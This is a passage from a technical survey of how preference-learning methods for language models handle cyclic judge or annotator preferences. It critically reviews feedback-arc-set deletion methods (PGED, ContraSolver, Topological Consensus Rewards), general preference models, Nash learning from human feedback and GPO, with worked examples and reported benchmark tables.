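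The shortcut can also go wrong in a simple case. Suppose a judge compares every pair of ten responses and makes one mistake, placing the last above the first. The graph then has no sinks or sources, and the first and second responses both have eight wins and one loss. If the procedure takes the second response before the first, it deletes a correct edge as well as the wrong one. An exact search would delete only the wrong one, so there is little reason to use the shortcut for ten responses.

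### The worked example again

In the example where A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 70% and C beats A 60%, the weakest majority edge is C→A. Deleting it leaves A→B→C, which gives the order A, B, C. This order agrees with more of the individual verdicts than the Bradley–Terry order A, C, B.

After the deletion, the graph no longer records that C usually beats A. GraphDPO would not compare the two directly, but the path through B would still require A to score above C. A developer who fills in missing edges by transitivity would also add A→C, which contradicts the judges' preference.

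### Merging several judges

PGED (Preference Graph Ensemble and Denoising), by Hu and colleagues, merges the preference graphs of several judges. It then removes cycles by deleting an approximately minimum feedback arc set, and ranks each response by how many others it can reach along the remaining edges.

To test it, they had Qwen2-72B write ten responses to each question on five benchmarks covering programming, mathematics and general assistance. Judges compared the responses, and the top-ranked one counted as the answer. The table shows the average score.

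| Judges | Without cycle removal | With cycle removal |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 52.04 | 53.33 |
| Mistral-7B | 52.73 | 53.61 |
| Qwen2-7B | 52.25 | 53.54 |
| Qwen2-72B | 53.07 | 55.02 |
| The three small judges, merged | 54.87 | 56.98 |

Removing cycles helped in every row, and the merged small judges did better than the much larger judge. With Qwen2-72B as the judge, removal also beat a Bradley–Terry ranking, which averaged 53.88.

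The size of the gain is less certain. An earlier version of the paper, *Language Model Preference Evaluation with Multiple Weak Evaluators* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), reported 56.05 for the full method and the same 54.87 without cycle removal. The gain grew from 1.18 to 2.11 points between versions, although the scores without cycle removal stayed the same to two decimal places. The benchmarks are also fairly small. HumanEval has 164 problems, so the 2.6-point gain there is about four problems.

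The comparison may also be uneven. Counting reachable responses works only after the cycles are removed, because all the responses in a cycle can reach one another. The version that kept the cycles must therefore have left many responses tied or used a different ranking rule, and either could account for part of the gain.

Hu and colleagues also used PGED to choose training data. They generated eight responses to each of 5,000 prompts with Qwen1.5-14B, used each method to select responses, and trained Llama-2-7B to imitate the selected ones. This is instruction tuning, so the model wasn't trained on preference pairs. The table shows how often the trained model beat the original on four sets of instructions.

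| Selection method | AlpacaEval | LIMA | Koala | Self-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random response | 47.10% | 58.52% | 60.46% | 44.55% |
| Longest response | 49.99% | 59.21% | 64.04% | 50.62% |
| ContraSolver | 51.12% | 58.97% | 63.36% | 50.84% |
| PGED | 53.50% | 60.80% | 65.91% | 52.47% |

PGED came first on all four. But the experiment didn't test PGED without cycle removal, so the lead could come entirely from merging three judges. ContraSolver, which also looks for contradictions, used one judge and did barely better than picking the longest response.

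### What the recovery theorem requires

Hu and colleagues also prove that their approach can recover the true preferences. They start from a true acyclic graph $G$ with $|A|$ edges and $U$ pairs that have no edge. Each of $N$ judges sees a distorted copy, in which every true edge is reversed with probability $\delta_1=0.5-\epsilon$ and every unlinked pair gets an edge in a random direction with probability $\delta_2$. If all these errors are independent, the merged graph still contains all of $G$ after cycle removal with probability at least

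$$1-2|A|\,e^{-N\epsilon^2/2}-2U\exp\!\left(-\frac{N\epsilon^2}{6U^2\delta_2+2U\epsilon}\right).$$

The chance of failure falls exponentially with the number of judges, as long as each judge is right more often than not. But the bound is useful only for large numbers of judges. If ten responses have a strict true ranking, then $|A|=45$ and $U=0$. With judges that are right 80% of the time, the bound guarantees a 95% chance of success only if there are at least 167 of them. For the three judges in the experiments, the lower bound on the chance of success is negative, so it guarantees nothing. With 167 independent judges of that quality, majority votes would almost certainly be right on every pair, leaving no majority cycles to remove.

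Two of the theorem's assumptions are also doubtful in practice. It requires an exact minimum feedback arc set, while PGED uses the greedy shortcut. It also assumes that the judges err independently, but language models share biases. If all three judges favor long answers, they will make the same mistakes, and adding similar judges won't help.

The theorem guarantees only that the true edges remain in the cleaned graph. When two responses are really tied, the graph may still contain a false edge between them.

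### Trusting the more confident verdict

*ContraSolver* (Zhang, Yin and Wan, 2024) resolves contradictions in the preferences of a language model that judges its own responses. It weights each edge by the model's confidence in the verdict.

ContraSolver begins with a *maximum spanning tree*, the most confident set of edges that connects all the responses without forming a loop, even when edge directions are ignored. It then goes through the remaining edges, starting with the least confident, and marks each one as contradictory if adding it would create a cycle. The other edges in that cycle become training pairs for DPO. After checking them all, it adds the most confident remaining edge that adds new information and repeats the check.

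If we treat the percentages in the worked example as confidences, the tree consists of A→B and B→C. The edge C→A would close a cycle, so ContraSolver marks it as contradictory and trains on the other two. ContraSolver does not train on edges that belong to no cycle, because it aims to correct the model where it contradicts itself.

This method can fail when the model is confident about a wrong comparison. Suppose the true order is A, B, C, D, but the model is 95% sure that D beats A. It ranks the other pairs correctly, with confidences of 90% for A→B, 85% for B→C, 80% for C→D, 75% for A→C and 70% for B→D. ContraSolver adds the wrong edge, D→A, to the tree first. It then marks the correct edges B→D and C→D as contradictory and trains on D→A. A minimum feedback arc set would delete D→A instead, because its weight of 0.95 is less than the combined 1.50 of B→D and C→D.

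Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has scientifically validated the assumption that confident preferences are more reliable. Their experiments support it for one of two models. They compared ContraSolver with training on the same number of random pairs, and on the same number of the most confident pairs. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the share of safe responses changed as follows:

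| Model | Before training | Random pairs | Most confident pairs | ContraSolver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 65.8% | 71.9% | 86.0% | 90.0% |
| Vicuna-7B | 7.9% | 21.2% | 21.4% | 21.7% |

For Llama, most of the gain comes from choosing confident pairs, and looking for cycles adds four points. For Vicuna, all three choices do equally well on this test, though ContraSolver did clearly better at continuing movie reviews positively (72.1% against 66.5% for the most confident pairs).

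After training, both models also contradicted themselves less. The share of prompts with a cycle fell from 30.6% to 18.9% for Vicuna on SafeEdit, another set of harmful requests, and from 13.3% to 10.4% for Llama. Zhang and colleagues measured this on the training prompts and didn't report it for the two simpler selection methods. Ordinary DPO on self-labeled pairs might have reduced the contradictions just as much.

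### Rewards from a cleaned graph

Liu, Zhang and colleagues, whose cycle rates for RewardBench 2 appeared earlier, remove cycles during reinforcement learning. They introduced the method in October 2025 as Deconflicted Graph Rewards and renamed it Topological Consensus Rewards in the May 2026 version of their paper.

For each prompt, the language model writes several responses and a judge compares every pair. The method then deletes an approximately minimum feedback arc set, which is a set of comparisons whose removal leaves the graph without cycles. Each response's reward is its wins minus its losses in the remaining graph. A standard algorithm such as GRPO then trains the model on these rewards.

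On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts that GPT-4.1 graded, the October version reported a score of 52.7, compared with 51.4 for raw win rates. These were the highest scores reached during training, from two runs. A peak is a poor basis for comparison because it partly measures luck, and two runs aren't enough to tell how much luck. The May version instead averages five runs and picks the point to test using separate prompts. An ablation, which changes one part of a method at a time, appears in both versions:

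| Treatment of cycles | October 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all edges (raw win rates) | 51.2 | 51.6 ± 1.0 |
| Delete random edges from cycles | 51.6 | 51.6 ± 0.9 |
| Reverse random edges in cycles | 51.0 | 51.0 ± 1.0 |
| Delete an approximately minimum set | 52.7 | 52.9 ± 1.1 |
| Hodge decomposition | not listed | 52.5 ± 1.0 |

The ± figures are standard deviations across runs. With five runs per method, the 1.3-point gap between the first and fourth rows is about two standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap this large about 9% of the time.

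The last row is another reason for caution, because it is 0.9 points away from the first row when the two should differ only through chance and the treatment of ties. If every pair gets one verdict of equal strength, a Hodge decomposition scores each response by its wins minus its losses, divided by the number of responses. This is the win rate on a different scale, and GRPO removes differences of scale when it standardizes the rewards.

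A further test provides better evidence. It repeated the comparison with four different sets of judging instructions, and cycle removal beat raw win rates each time, by 0.8 to 1.7 points. The average gain is 1.2 points, with a standard error of about 0.3 if the runs were independent, so the improvement is probably real but small. It may not all come from removing cycles, though. The smallest gain came with instructions under which only 2.3% of four-response graphs had a cycle. Without a cycle, the two methods give GRPO the same signal unless they count ties differently. These instructions also told the judge to call a tie whenever it was in doubt, so the handling of ties may explain part of the gain.

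Liu, Zhang and colleagues take the poor result for reversal as a sign that discarding a doubtful verdict is safer than reversing it. Their ablation is too noisy to show this, because random reversal scored 0.6 points below random deletion, about one standard error.

### Inventing a winner

The main objection to deleting edges is that it can create a preference the data don't support. Suppose a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, once each. Every response has one win and one loss, so the three tie on raw win rate and the prompt has no effect on training. Deleting any one of the three edges breaks the cycle, so each edge is a minimum feedback arc set. If the algorithm happens to delete C→A, the rewards become +1 for A, 0 for B and −1 for C.

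GRPO makes this worse because its rescaling gives an arbitrary choice the same weight as a clear ranking. It turns these rewards into 1.22, 0 and −1.22. If the judge had consistently ranked A above B above C, the rewards would have been +2, 0 and −2, and GRPO would have turned them into the same numbers.

When the cycle comes from a disagreement between people, deleting an edge also favors some of them over others. In the earlier example, three annotators ranked the responses A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Deleting C→A leaves the first annotator's ranking, deleting A→B leaves the second's, and deleting B→C leaves the third's.

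Defenders of deletion reply that most cycles in a judge's verdicts are noise, and that the errors can be found from the structure of the graph. Liu, Zhang and colleagues point out that a correct edge can be part of a cycle only if some other verdict in the cycle is wrong. A wrong edge between two responses that are far apart in quality forms a cycle with almost every response that ranks between them. The edges in the most cycles are therefore the most likely to be wrong.

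This argument is sound for large errors, but not for small ones. Suppose a judge compares every pair and makes exactly one mistake. Whether deletion can find it depends on how far apart the two responses are in the true ranking:

| Places apart | Possible mistakes, 4 responses | Possible mistakes, 10 responses | What a minimum set deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 9 | Nothing, since there is no cycle |
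| 2 | 2 | 8 | Any one of three edges |
| 3 or more | 1 | 28 | The wrong edge |

When a judge misorders two responses that are two places apart in the ranking, the mistake creates a symmetric three-way cycle, and deletion has only a one-in-three chance of removing the mistaken edge. Two of the three mistakes that create a cycle are of this kind with four responses, but only 8 of 36 are with ten. Judges make more mistakes between responses of similar quality, though, so these ambiguous cases are probably more common than the counts suggest.

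Even when deletion removes the mistaken comparison, the ranking may not change much. If the worst of ten responses wrongly beats the best, ranking by raw win rate ties the best response with the second best at the top, and the worst with the ninth best at the bottom. Deleting the mistake breaks both ties correctly and leaves the rest of the order unchanged.

A more careful rule would delete an edge only if it belongs to every minimum feedback arc set, and treat the responses in any remaining cycle as tied. For GraphDPO, that would mean removing all the edges among those responses. It would be better to judge the pairs in the cycle a few more times, because unequal counts would show which edge is the weakest. If the counts stay balanced, the cycle probably isn't noise, and a tie is the more accurate result.

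### Do accurate judges produce more cycles?

Liu, Zhang and colleagues found that more accurate judges had more cycles, with a correlation of 0.98 between accuracy and cycle rate. We would expect the opposite if cycles are mostly noise. The researchers conclude that instructions that make a judge more accurate also make its verdicts noisier, which would make cycle removal most useful for the best judges.

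The correlation comes from four sets of instructions, all given to the same judge. With so few points, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.35 to almost 1.

Ties are also a likely explanation, since they lower both the measured accuracy and the cycle rate. Two of the four sets list the same criteria in the same order, but one tells the judge to look for a clear winner and the other to prefer a tie to a mistake. The set that favors ties produced lower accuracy and fewer cycles. The correlation may therefore mostly reflect how often the judge declared a tie, so it isn't good evidence that accurate judges are noisier.

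### Cycles as a measure of the judge

Two 2026 papers use cycles to assess or filter a judge's verdicts, but don't turn a cleaned graph into training rewards. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) measures a judge's inconsistency by the size of its minimum feedback arc set, which it approximates with the algorithm by Eades and colleagues. This size is more informative than the share of graphs with a cycle because it distinguishes a graph with one bad edge from a graph with many.

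The size is hard to interpret on its own because it grows with the number of comparisons, so the paper compares it with the sizes for 50 graphs that have the same edges but random directions. The paper also repeats the questions with 50 different prompts and finds that small changes in wording affect both how consistent a model is and which items it prefers.

*Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) also varies the wording of prompts, then uses the number of inconsistent cycles of three and four items to decide which of the resulting comparison data to discard. Discarding an intermediate amount worked best for both judges tested, GPT-5 and Prometheus, though Prometheus, the weaker judge, often needed more data discarded. Changing the relative weight of the two cycle lengths by a factor of 100 made little difference to the final ranking.

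## Training objectives that accept cycles

A developer has to delete edges only if the training method needs a ranking. The developer can instead train a model to predict how often each response beats each of the others. These predictions can form a cycle without contradicting each other, as in rock-paper-scissors. It is harder to decide what a language model should write when every response loses to some other response.

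### Predicting pairs instead of scoring responses

The most direct approach is a pairwise preference network, which reads the prompt and two responses together and outputs the probability that the first response is better. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) suggests starting with a judge model and training it further on human comparisons. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the prediction for a pair is the share of people who prefer the first response. Unlike Bradley–Terry scores, this prediction doesn't depend on how often the developer compared each pair.

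The drawback is that the network needs more computation than a reward model. To compare eight responses, it has to process 28 pairs, or 56 if the developer presents each pair in both orders to counter position bias, while a reward model processes only the eight responses.

The general preference model in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* also processes each response once, but it gives the response a vector (a list of numbers) instead of a single score. With two numbers per response, $(a_i,b_i)$, the predicted log-odds that response $i$ beats response $j$ are

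$$s(i\succ j)=a_i b_j-b_i a_j.$$

Swapping the two responses changes only the formula's sign. This property, called skew symmetry, rules out position bias. If $b$ is 1 for every response, the formula becomes $a_i-a_j$, which is the Bradley–Terry model.

When $b$ varies, the formula can represent a cycle. Each vector can be drawn as an arrow from the center of a clock face. Response $i$ beats response $j$ if the shorter turn from $i$'s arrow to $j$'s is counterclockwise. Three arrows of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart, therefore form a cycle in which each response beats the next 70% of the time.

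Two numbers per response can represent any win rates among three responses, as long as none is exactly 0% or 100%. In the earlier example, A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 70% and C beats A 60%. The vectors A = (1, 0), B = (0, 2.20) and C = (−0.385, −0.405) give the matching log-odds of 2.20, 0.85 and 0.41. Four responses may need four numbers each.

The researchers trained a more restricted version, which gives every vector a length of 1 and multiplies the result by a strength that depends only on the prompt. With two numbers per response, this version can't reproduce the example, because A's log-odds against B are larger than the other two log-odds combined. Using four numbers per response removes this limitation.

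On four datasets built to contain cycles, the general preference model predicted every test comparison correctly, while Bradley–Terry models got between 50% and 63% right. Scores can agree with at most two of the three preferences in a three-way cycle, so the maximum for a Bradley–Terry model was 67%, and three of the four results were close to it. The test comparisons came from the training dataset, so the experiment shows that the general preference model can represent cycles but is weak evidence that it can predict them for new prompts.

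On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the average score rose from 74.9 to 82.3 for a 2-billion-parameter model and from 90.6 to 91.9 for an 8-billion-parameter model. These are the best results among the four vector sizes tested. RewardBench mostly has one better and one worse response per prompt, so the gains can't be attributed to handling cycles.

### Two copies of a model compete

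A preference model can predict who wins each comparison, but it doesn't determine which response to write. Munos and colleagues turn this choice into a game, in which two copies of a language model answer the same prompt and each tries to produce the preferred response. The goal is

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}\;P(\pi\succ\pi'),$$

where $P(\pi\succ\pi')$ is the probability that a response from model $\pi$ beats one from model $\pi'$. The solution is a *Nash equilibrium*, where neither player can do better by changing its strategy alone. Because the game is the same for both players, a model at the equilibrium wins at least half the time against any opponent.

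In the example with A, B and C, suppose the opponent always writes A. Its chance of winning is 40 percentage points above even when our model writes B and 10 points below even when our model writes C. For these to cancel out, our model must write C four times as often as B. The same calculation for an opponent that always writes B shows that our model must write C twice as often as A. The equilibrium probabilities of A, B and C are therefore 2/7, 1/7 and 4/7.

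| Strategy | Most damaging opponent | Win rate against it |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | Always C | 40% |
| Always B | Always A | 10% |
| Always C | Always B | 30% |
| Equilibrium | All do equally well | 50% |

The Bradley–Terry fit ranked the responses A, C, B, and deleting the weakest edge gave A, B, C. The equilibrium gives C the highest probability, although neither ranking put it first. C is the only response that beats A, but only narrowly, so C needs a high probability to offset A's large advantage over B.

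In a three-way cycle, each response's equilibrium probability is proportional to the winning margin between the other two. If A beat B 100% of the time instead of 90%, A's probability would fall from 29% to 25%, and C's would rise from 57% to 62.5%. A response's equilibrium probability is therefore a poor measure of its quality.

The equilibrium guarantees a 50% win rate, but another policy can do better against a particular opponent. If the opponent picks one of the three responses at random, always writing A wins 60% of the time, while the equilibrium wins only 50%.

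### When the equilibrium is a mixture

Liu, Long and colleagues prove that, if no two responses are tied, the equilibrium is a single response exactly when one response beats every other by a majority (a Condorcet winner). Otherwise, the equilibrium is a *mixed strategy*, which chooses among several responses at random.

If a model always writes the same response and some other response beats it more than half the time, an opponent can exploit this by always writing that other response. A mixture must contain at least three responses, because with only two, the model would do better to always write the one that beats the other.

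The equilibrium policy always produces the Condorcet winner when there is one, even if weaker responses form a cycle. In the earlier example where A, B and C form a cycle but D beats all three, it always produces D. Bradley–Terry scores can rank another response first, as they did with the five annotators.

Voting theorists have studied the same solution since the 1960s under the name *maximal lottery*. A maximal lottery gives each candidate a probability, chosen so that no rival would beat the randomly drawn candidate more than half the time on average. Cai and Zheng point out that the Nash equilibrium is a maximal lottery over responses. Maura-Rivero and colleagues also connected language-model alignment to maximal lotteries in 2025.

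The preference graph shows which responses can appear in the mixture. When every pair has a majority, the graph's first strongly connected component is the *top cycle*, also called the Smith set. It is the smallest group of responses that all beat every response outside the group.

Liu, Long and colleagues prove that an equilibrium never uses a response from outside the top cycle. If a model sometimes did, an opponent could copy its strategy but draw again whenever the result fell outside the top cycle. The opponent would win half of the comparisons in which the model's response was in the top cycle and more than half of the others, so it would win more than half overall, which is impossible against an equilibrium.

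The equilibrium may still give no probability to some responses in the top cycle. In one of their examples, the top cycle has four responses. The equilibrium gives three of them a probability of one third each and the fourth none, because the fourth wins only 44% of its comparisons against that mixture.

### Errors near a tie

These guarantees apply to the preferences used in the game. If the preference model is wrong about a close pair, the top cycle may change. In the example, if C beats A 51% of the time, the equilibrium policy produces A about 33% of the time. If C's win rate falls to 49%, A becomes the Condorcet winner and the policy always produces it.

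Munos and colleagues present stability as an advantage of the equilibrium. In their example, three groups of people have preferences that form a cycle. A slight change in the groups' sizes can change which response has the highest reward, but it barely changes the equilibrium probabilities. The equilibrium is stable in this way when all the majorities are clear but not when one is nearly tied, as the jump from 33% to 100% shows.

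According to Liu, Long and colleagues, a 2025 follow-up by Shi and colleagues studies whether game-based methods still choose the Condorcet winner, or stay within the top cycle, when the preferences are noisy. An exact equilibrium always stays within the top cycle of the *estimated* preferences, so the risk is that errors let a bad response into that cycle.

Such an error can badly distort the equilibrium. Suppose a preference model compares ten responses and gives the better one a 90% chance of winning in every pair except one, where it mistakenly gives the worst response a 60% chance of beating the best. The equilibrium policy then produces the best response 44% of the time, the second best 11% and the worst 44%. If every pair is compared equally often, Bradley–Terry scores would rank all ten correctly. Deleting the one edge that causes the cycles would also give the correct ranking.

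### Staying close to the reference model

In practice, Nash learning includes the same kind of KL penalty as RLHF. Munos and colleagues reduce each player's payoff by $\tau$ times that player's divergence from the reference model. They do this because the preference model is more accurate on text like its training data, and because a developer may want to keep the trained model close to one known to be safe.

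The penalty also ensures that there is only one equilibrium and smooths out jumps near a tie. But it changes the solution. Suppose the reference model writes A, B and C equally often:

| Penalty weight $\tau$ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 29% | 14% | 57% |
| 0.01 | 31% | 13% | 56% |
| 0.1 | 43% | 15% | 42% |

At $\tau=0.1$, A is slightly more likely than C, and an opponent that always writes A wins 51.7% of the time. The theorems about Condorcet winners and the top cycle assume that $\tau$ is close to zero. With a larger penalty, a response outside the top cycle can keep some probability because the reference model often writes it.

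A larger penalty also makes the equilibrium easier to find. In ordinary self-play, the model's strategy can circle around the equilibrium without settling. Nash-MD, the algorithm that Munos and colleagues propose, avoids this by making the model compete against a blend of its current self and the reference model. They prove that after $T$ steps the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the model is at most

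$$\frac{8}{\tau^2(T+1)}.$$

This bound guarantees a divergence below 0.01 after about 80,000 steps for $\tau=0.1$ and 8 million for $\tau=0.01$. It's a worst-case result for a model that can set each response's probability separately, so it doesn't directly apply to a large neural network.

"Nash Learning from Human Feedback" also tested a practical version of its method on summaries of Reddit posts, with PaLM 2 as the judge. The best Nash-MD model beat an RLHF model 60% of the time, while plain self-play beat it 49% of the time. The Nash and RLHF approaches relied on different preference and reward models, and the experiment wasn't intended to show that one was better.

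### General Preference Optimization, step by step

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, which appeared at a major machine learning conference in 2025, includes a training method that works with its vector scores. General Preference Optimization (GPO) repeats four steps:

1. The current language model writes several responses to each prompt.
2. The preference model predicts the log-odds for every pair.
3. Each response gets the average of its log-odds against all the sampled responses, counting zero against itself.
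4. Training moves the log-probability of each response up or down by an amount proportional to its average.

Suppose the model writes A, B and C once each. Their averages are 0.60, −0.45 and −0.15, the same as their scores from the Hodge decomposition. In the first round, GPO therefore makes A more likely, just as training on those scores would. Later rounds differ because the averages change. C beats A, so C's average rises as A becomes more common. Once C is common, B starts to gain.

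The convergence proof for GPO covers the average of the models from all rounds, but a developer would normally deploy only the last model, which may still be cycling. GPO also optimizes log-odds rather than win rate, so lopsided preferences count for more. In the example, this raises C's equilibrium share from 57% to 64%.

The researchers ran three rounds of GPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, once with a Bradley–Terry reward model and once with the general preference model. GPT-4-Turbo then compared the results with its own answers to AlpacaEval instructions:

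| Preference model | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 23.3% | 23.1% | 1,959 |
| Bradley–Terry, 2B | 44.2% | 42.2% | 2,151 |
| General, 2B | 48.3% | 37.7% | 2,582 |
| Bradley–Terry, 8B | 38.6% | 40.4% | 1,969 |
| General, 8B | 41.5% | 39.0% | 3,249 |

The general preference model led on the raw win rate but fell behind after the adjustment for length. The same happened with SPPO, an earlier self-play method that uses win rates instead of log-odds. The higher raw win rates may therefore come mostly from longer answers, which judges tend to favor. The experiment also doesn't isolate prompts with cyclic preferences, the only ones where the general preference model has a clear theoretical advantage.

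Later work has concentrated on making self-play more stable. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) analyzes a simple self-play method and finds that it may be unstable. The method is equivalent to IPO, the squared-error alternative to DPO, with responses sampled during training. The paper proposes Nash Prox, which splits training into a series of better-behaved problems, each of which penalizes moving too far from a recent version of the model. It proves convergence for the final model rather than for an average of earlier ones, and the proof allows for models whose response probabilities depend on shared parameters.

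### What a mixture does for people who disagree

The case for Nash learning is strongest when a cycle comes from real disagreement. In the earlier example, three annotators each have a different favorite, and the equilibrium gives each response a probability of one third. This treats all three annotators equally, unlike deleting an edge.

The mixture treats the annotators equally, but each still gets their least favorite response a third of the time, as often as their favorite. If the model always wrote A, one annotator would always get their favorite and another would always get their least favorite. The mixture spreads the disappointment more evenly without reducing the total. Reducing the total would require giving the model information about who is asking.

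A mixture also appears only when there is no Condorcet winner. If only two responses are available and 51% of people prefer the first, the equilibrium policy always produces the first, and the other 49% never get the response they prefer. Cai and Zheng show that offering users several responses from such a model may hardly help, because the responses can all be the same.

They propose a game with more players, in which each player's response competes against those of all the others. A model at the symmetric equilibrium can write $k$ responses and let the user choose. The probability that the user's choice is at least as good as a single response from any other model is then at least $k/(k+1)$, or 80% for four responses. But self-play is not generally guaranteed to reach the equilibrium in games with more than two players.

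Even the two-player version takes more computation than DPO, which can train on a fixed set of comparisons. GPO needs a separate preference model, and the language model must write new responses in every round. The extra computation is easiest to justify when many people's preferences form a clear cycle among good responses.
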